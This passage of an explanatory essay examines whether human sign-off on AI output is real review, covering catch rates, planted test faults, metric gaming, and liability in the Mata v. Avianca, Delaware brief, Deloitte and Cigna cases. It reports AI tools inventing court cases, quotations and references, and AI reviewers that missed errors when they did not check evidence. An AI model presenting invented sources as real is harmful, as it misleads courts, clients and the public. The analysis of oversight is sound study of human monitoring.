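
A falling number of corrections can also mislead managers, who, as Naito notes, see only the errors that somebody detects. In the example, reviewers find 30 faults and miss 20. If the catch rate fell to 20%, they would find 10 and miss 40. A monthly report that counted only the faults found would then show errors falling by two-thirds.

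A very short review time can show that the reviewer didn't check properly. The lender can time several trained people as they open the account, compare the payments and read the refund procedure. If nobody can do this in under three minutes, a 20-second approval was not a full review. A longer time is much weaker evidence that the reviewer did check properly. In the coding experiment, people averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but they probably spent some of the extra time repairing the defect.

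Which evidence the reviewer opened may matter more. *Counting the Bandages* tested AI reviewers on briefs with wrong figures. The reviewers corrected the error in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it, and all 16 missed errors came from reviews where they did not. People can open a page without reading it, so a log of opened documents would be weaker evidence about human reviewers.

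Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for these tests. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that a new display helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A company that judged the display by speed and user surveys would have thought its reviews had improved.

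### Proposed indicators and published results

Several 2026 papers propose ways to tell whether review is substantive. Besides catch rates and comparisons of override and error rates, Ghanem suggests testing reviewers on seeded faults without AI help, comparing review times with the time available, and auditing records for missing evidence. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, also suggest tracking override quality, escalation rates, and near-miss reports, and analyzing afterward whether reviewers could have changed the outcome.

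These are proposals, and neither paper tests whether organisations that score well release fewer faults. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come closer to a practical test by evaluating an AI agent together with its review policy. They treat the reviewer's success rate as something to measure or state as an assumption. In their medical audit example, two agents had almost the same accuracy alone, 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first agent's cases and 29.6% of the second's.

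Official guidance rarely provides a pass mark. Yorke examined 37 UK and EU documents and found that they call for testing and oversight but leave many choices about measures and thresholds to organisations. The lender can work backwards from the fault rate it will accept. With *e* = 5% and *f* = 2%, it would need a catch rate of about 81% to cut the faulty share of approved replies to 1%.

No company appears to have published a catch rate for its own staff's sign-offs on AI output. The airport hit rates are the nearest operational figures, but they concern a different task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives a rare public account of a failed test. Its author audited an approval queue designed to reserve certain decisions for people. The queue failed the audit, and the author concluded that having a queue did not show that it affected the outcome.

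### When the measure becomes the goal

Each of these measures is easy to distort once someone's pay or job depends on it. A minimum override rate would encourage needless edits, and a minimum review time would encourage people to leave files open. A target for catching seeded errors could lead reviewers to look for signs of a seed instead of checking the case. Ghanem recommends keeping test cases secret and replacing them regularly.

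Managers can also distort the results by planting easy faults or excluding disputed cases. In Yorke's experiment, dropping the questions on which the configurations disagreed raised one configuration's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0%, though its answers had not changed. Someone outside the review team should therefore choose which faults to plant and decide in advance how to score them.

Monitoring staff more closely may not produce better evidence. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded their participants' eye movements, heart and breathing measures, and typing. Neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measures reliably showed who had dealt with a defect. Pauses in typing were more informative. On average, people spent 62% of the time not typing on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. A manager who treated these pauses as idleness might penalise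 people who were reading.

The lender can tell reviewers that it plants errors, but not when. It can use individual results for coaching, but they are weak grounds for discipline because, with 20 planted errors, two equally good reviewers can differ by several catches by chance.

A very poor result still requires action, because it casts doubt on outputs the reviewer has already approved. In its toolkit, the ICO asks organisations to have a process for re-reviewing or overturning decisions, for instance if there is "one rogue human reviewer". If a reviewer catches 2 of 20 seeded errors in loan refusals, the lender should have another officer recheck the refusals that reviewer recently approved, starting with those where the applicant could still be helped.

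## Who is responsible when an approved output is wrong

If the lender's credit officer approves a wrong refusal, the applicant's claim will normally be against the lender, because employers are generally liable for mistakes their staff make at work. The officer may still face discipline, and members of a licensed profession can also have to answer personally to a court or regulator. Different parties have borne the consequences of failures in law, consulting and health insurance.

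### Court filings with invented citations

A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its legal arguments or that there is a serious case for changing the law. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyer for a passenger suing an airline over an injury used ChatGPT to look for precedents, and it supplied court decisions that did not exist. The lawyer was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague signed the filing. The colleague read none of the cited cases because he trusted the lawyer, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years.

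The airline's lawyers reported that they could not find the cases the passenger's lawyers had cited. When the court asked for copies, the passenger's lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had made up. In June 2023 the judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a single $5,000 penalty. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith, partly because they kept defending the cases after the airline's warning.

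*AI Hallucination Cases*, by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, lists court decisions in which a party relied on material that AI had invented. The list held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill (2026) reported 2,184 decisions by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. The count does not measure how often lawyers file unchecked work, because it includes people who represent themselves and because courts and opponents now know what to look for.

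Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, examined a sample of 114 cases and found that the lawyers came overwhelmingly from solo or small firms. Such firms may have nobody available for a second check.

Some penalties now go well beyond the one in *Mata*. A New York federal judge ended a case because of false citations and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a Massachusetts federal judge barred a lawyer from an insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer in a murder appeal over police testimony that ChatGPT had invented, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder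 conviction appeal*. Clients signed nothing, but they may lose the case or have to find a new lawyer halfway through it.

### A firm that had a sign-off rule

A 2026 Delaware case is closer to what a company with a review policy might face. In January, lawyers at a large Wilmington firm filed a brief containing invented quotations and legal propositions. The lawyer who signed it had used an AI tool to revise the text and first blamed a paralegal's review for the mistakes. His corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

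Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, held that the duty to check cannot be delegated to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program. The July order required the signer to provide a timeline of how the AI's text got into the brief and to state what instructions the paralegal was given, which tools were used for checking, and whether he had read the cited decisions before filing the correction. The firm had to produce its written AI policies and show how it had communicated them to the people involved. A log recording only a name and a time would have provided almost none of this information.

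The final ruling came in November. Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the signer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the tool. He had given the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the citations himself. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to check anything the AI produced for mistakes and omissions, and over 200 of its staff had already taken a course on AI ethics.

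Under Delaware's rule, a firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances. Brinsa writes that the court treated the policy and training as exceptional circumstances. The court ordered the signer to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalise the firm. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026) also reports this outcome.

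The firm's sign-off rule protected the firm but did not stop the faulty brief. That seems fair on these facts, because the signer knew the rule, had the seniority to follow it and could have opened the cited cases. The same protection would be much less fair if a firm had the same rule but gave its lawyers no time to comply.

### California's law on lawyers' use of AI

The main prohibition in California's SB 574, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is that an attorney "shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence". The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes this as a ban on "fully handing over core legal work", such as drafting briefs or providing legal judgment. However, the act's text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), does not define delegation, and the prohibition does not include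 the words "fully" or "core".

The act allows some use of AI, because it sets duties for attorneys who use it "to assist" them. They must take reasonable steps to verify its output and correct errors, and must tell the court when they used it for a document they submit. They may enter confidential information only into a system restricted to people they have authorised and who have a duty to protect it. The law firm Holland & Knight, quoted in Carolino's *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (2026), reads the ban as permitting AI research and drafting while the attorney remains responsible for the legal judgment. In *SB 574 Advances* (2026), another firm, Farella Braun + Martel, expects the ban to deter little AI use.

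The rule on citations is stricter. An attorney responsible for submitting a court filing must have "personally verified" every citation in it, whether the citation came from AI, a colleague or an old brief, so a paralegal's check is not enough. An earlier draft required "the" responsible attorney to have "read and verified" each citation, and Farella Braun + Martel show that legislators changed "the" to "an" and dropped "read". A junior lawyer on the case might therefore be able to do the checking for the signer. A lawyer might also argue that confirming a case exists is enough to verify the citation, but that check would miss the Delaware mistake, in which real cases did not support what the brief claimed.

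Holland & Knight describes the rule as covering every citation in a California court filing. Discovery motions, which are disputes over what evidence each side must hand over, appear to be an exception because the act puts the rule in a section of the state's procedural code that does not apply to them. The general duty to take reasonable steps still covers AI output used in those motions.

A court can sanction attorneys, law firms or parties for breaking the citation rule, though it may not fine a client who has a lawyer. Usually, whoever made the filing first gets 21 days to withdraw or correct it. Firms share responsibility for their lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional, so a California firm could try the argument that succeeded in Delaware. Arbitrators may not delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI. The successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 574*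 (2026) show that legislators removed a clause that would also have made arbitrators responsible for every aspect of an award.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, then noticed that it cited nonexistent academic works. It also contained an invented quotation attributed to a federal court judgment.

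A corrected version appeared in October 2025, with more than a dozen references removed and a disclosure that the team had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, under the department's licence. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations.

Deloitte's report contained false references and the firm refunded part of its fee, but it has not been established how the references got past review. Deloitte did not publicly blame the AI for the errors, and the corrected report did not explain who had checked the original references. Because Deloitte had issued the report in its own name, the department could seek a refund without knowing which employee had approved it. The department had also accepted and published the report without noticing the errors. It could reasonably expect a consulting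 firm to check its own footnotes, but anyone who relied on the report was depending on both organisations.

### Cigna's bulk denials

Cigna, a US health insurer, used a system called PxDx that compared the procedure on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. The system applied fixed rules, and Cigna describes it as simple sorting technology that does not use AI. The case is relevant here because a company doctor signed the denial after the system flagged a mismatch.

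In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, from internal documents and interviews with former staff, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former doctor at the company described submitting denials in batches of 50 without opening the patients' files.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours. The reporters also found that one doctor had denied about 60,000 claims in one month. Even at one minute per claim, that would take 1,000 hours, and the longest month has only 744. If the figures are right, even a careful and courageous doctor could not have reviewed all the claims they signed.

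Cigna disputes this account, arguing that the system speeds up payment for routine procedures and that nobody is refused treatment, since the check happens afterward. A patient whose claim is denied can still end up with the bill.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, alleging that the company had denied claims without the medical review their plans promised. In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the suit and let other claims proceed. The judge accepted, for that ruling, that letting an algorithm decide medical necessity could conflict with a plan that assigned those decisions to a medical director. The ruling considered only whether the claims could succeed if the alleged facts were true, so it did not establish that Cigna had acted unlawfully or that any denial was wrong.

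The patients sued the company rather than the doctors, even though the doctors had signed.

### How responsibility divides

The person harmed usually needs only one party to claim from, and that is normally the organisation that acted on the output. Inside the organisation, the fairer test is who could have prevented the mistake. Suppose an officer at the lender signs a refusal based on a misread payslip:

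| What happened before the officer signed | Who was best placed to prevent the mistake |
|---|---|
| The officer had the payslip, enough time and the power to grant the loan, but did not open the file | The officer |
| A manager set a daily target that left two minutes per file | The manager |
| The lender never tested whether its officers notice misread payslips | The executives who approved the process |
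| The vendor changed the model and did not give the notice its contract required | The vendor, and the lender if it had no way to detect the change |

Several rows can apply at once. An officer with two minutes per file who signs without objecting has some responsibility, but less than the manager who set the target and could change it. The approval of a bad refusal shows only the officer's name, so the lender also needs to record workloads and denied requests for more time to show who was responsible.

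Vendors are the hardest to hold responsible. Courts can sanction lawyers, firms and parties, but the rule doesn't cover the company that made the chatbot. Software contracts often limit a vendor's liability to the fees paid or less. A lender can negotiate for compensation if the model performs worse than promised, but a small customer may have little bargaining power.

A vendor may still be directly liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, which makes hiring software, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. This was also an early ruling, and it did not decide whether the software discriminated.

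### The reviewer as a moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's 2019 paper discusses the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, where public accounts focused on operators' errors and gave less attention to the design of the systems they were using.

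Sign-off rules can create the same arrangement in an office. Naito cites Elish in arguing that oversight becomes nominal when reviewers persistently receive more material than they can handle, while people remain accountable for the errors that come to light. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly describe intellectual work moving from people to AI systems "without a matching transfer of accountability".

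The lawyers in *Mata* do not fit this description. They could have looked the cases up, nobody had given them an impossible workload, and the judge penalised them for things they chose to do. The Delaware signer had even more control. The paralegal in that case fits it better, because the signer at first blamed the paralegal's review for the mistake. The court refused to let the signer shift the blame to someone who had not signed.

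Courts can also consider a signer's lack of control. In another Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, a local lawyer who had received the filing at the last minute, accepted responsibility and was not penalized, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. An employee facing internal discipline may not get such a careful hearing.

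If the reporting is accurate, Cigna's doctors lacked control in the way Elish describes, but so far the company has taken most of the blame. The doctors would have become a crumple zone if Cigna had responded to the complaints by disciplining them for poor reviews. Deloitte paid in its own case, and no individual publicly took the blame.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Elish is mainly concerned with what happens after a failure, while Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, objects to what oversight rules do beforehand. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies call for. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, and shifts accountability from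 the officials and vendors who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

Green wrote about governments, but the argument applies to companies with little change. A lender's board might refuse to let a model with a 5% error rate reject applicants on its own, then approve the same model once someone adds "subject to review by a credit officer". If the officers catch few of the errors, applicants face nearly the same error rate that the board first refused to accept.

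Cigna's case, as the patients allege it, most closely matches Green's argument. The patients allege that the plan required a medical director to make the decision, but a director only signed, which made a bulk process look like individual medical judgment. The Delaware ruling fits Green's point about shifting blame, since the policy helped the firm while the signer was penalized. It does not fit the claim that people cannot do the review, because anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a quotation is real. Most failures in court filings happen because someone skipped a check they could have done, so Green's argument is weaker there.

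### What a named signer adds

People may check more carefully when their own name is on the result, as defenders of sign-off argue, and nobody can count the false citations that lawyers removed because they feared a fine. But the cases have kept multiplying despite publicity about sanctions, and the Delaware signer knew the risks better than most lawyers do. The incentive also depends on somebody finding the mistake. In court, the opponent gains by checking the filings, and an academic happened to read the footnotes in the Deloitte report. A patient who gets a denial letter may not know how long a doctor spent on it, so the doctor's name creates much less pressure.

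One argument for human sign-off is that it has long worked in other professions. Society relies on engineers to approve drawings, pharmacists to check prescriptions and auditors to sign accounts. These professions combine training with personal liability and a right to refuse. A structural engineer who has not seen the calculations can decline to approve a bridge, and the client cannot order a faster signature.

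Lawyers have the same protections, but the court cases show that these do not guarantee that the signer checks the work. The court could still identify who signed, require an explanation, and penalise a poor one. Cigna's doctors were trained and licensed, but the reported pace suggests that they had no practical way to refuse to sign a batch before reading the files. Without that power, the comparison with engineers fails. The lender's credit officers are in a weaker position still, because they usually have no licence to lose and no professional body to support them if they refuse. If the lender wants to copy professional sign-off, it has to give its officers the right to refuse, for instance by letting them return unread files at the end of the day without penalty.

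The last reply is that removing the reviewer may leave nobody accountable. This argument is strongest for court filings, because a judge who could not hold a signer accountable would have to deal with false citations one at a time and could not deter new ones. It is weaker for Deloitte, because the contract made the firm responsible regardless of who had approved the text. Cigna would also be responsible for a wrong denial with or without a doctor's signature, but the requirement for a doctor gave patients a specific promise to enforce. A company that removes the reviewer should therefore replace that promise with one that is at least as easy to enforce.

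### Alternatives to relying on a signature

Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution before it uses an algorithm. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned human oversight works, and get democratic approval for the plan. A company has no electorate, but its risk committee could demand the same evidence, using tests such as planting known faults in the review queue. This would have been a strong check on a process like the one reported at Cigna, because no test could show that doctors catch wrong denials in 1.2 seconds without opening a file. It would have helped less in Delaware, because a test might well have shown that the firm's lawyers are good at checking citations, and the signer would still have skipped the check on that brief.

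Holding the institution responsible, whatever its policy says, addresses that gap. If the Delaware firm had been liable regardless, it would have had a reason to go beyond training, for example by blocking a filing until someone attached the text of each cited case. Institutions also control the workload, which individual signers usually do not. However, a careless signer might feel safer, and a large firm would hardly notice a $2,500 penalty. A lender can avoid choosing between institution and signer by compensating applicants itself in every case and disciplining an officer only when they had the time, information and authority to do better.

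A company could also drop the signature, admit that the decision is automated, and offer an appeal. This is more honest than a review that nobody carries out, but whether it is better for the people affected depends on how many appeal. The reporters found that Cigna expected about 5% of people to appeal when it added one test to the system. If 5% of the 300,000 denied claims had led to appeals, doctors would have looked at 15,000, and the other 285,000 denials would have stood whether or not they were correct. Naito also argues that even if an automated system errs less often than people do, serious failures can increase when the number of decisions grows faster than the error rate falls. Automating openly and offering an appeal suits decisions that are small, easy to reverse and explained clearly enough for people to recognise a mistake.

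The remaining option is not to use AI for the task, or for the part that causes problems. Lawyers can use a model to improve their prose and get their citations only from a legal database. They would still have to recheck the quotations afterwards, because the Delaware errors came from a tool used to revise text. Deloitte's team could have built its reference list from documents it had in hand. An insurer could let software approve claims but send every proposed denial to a doctor with time to read it. That would cost more per denial, and the insurer would probably deny fewer claims.

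The lender has the same option. Its model could approve straightforward applications within agreed limits and pass the rest to an officer without a recommendation, so that the model never suggests a refusal. The main risk would then be wrong approvals. The lender would bear much of the loss from these, although borrowers who cannot afford the repayments would suffer too. A lender without enough staff to decide the remaining applications would not have had enough to review the model's refusals properly either.
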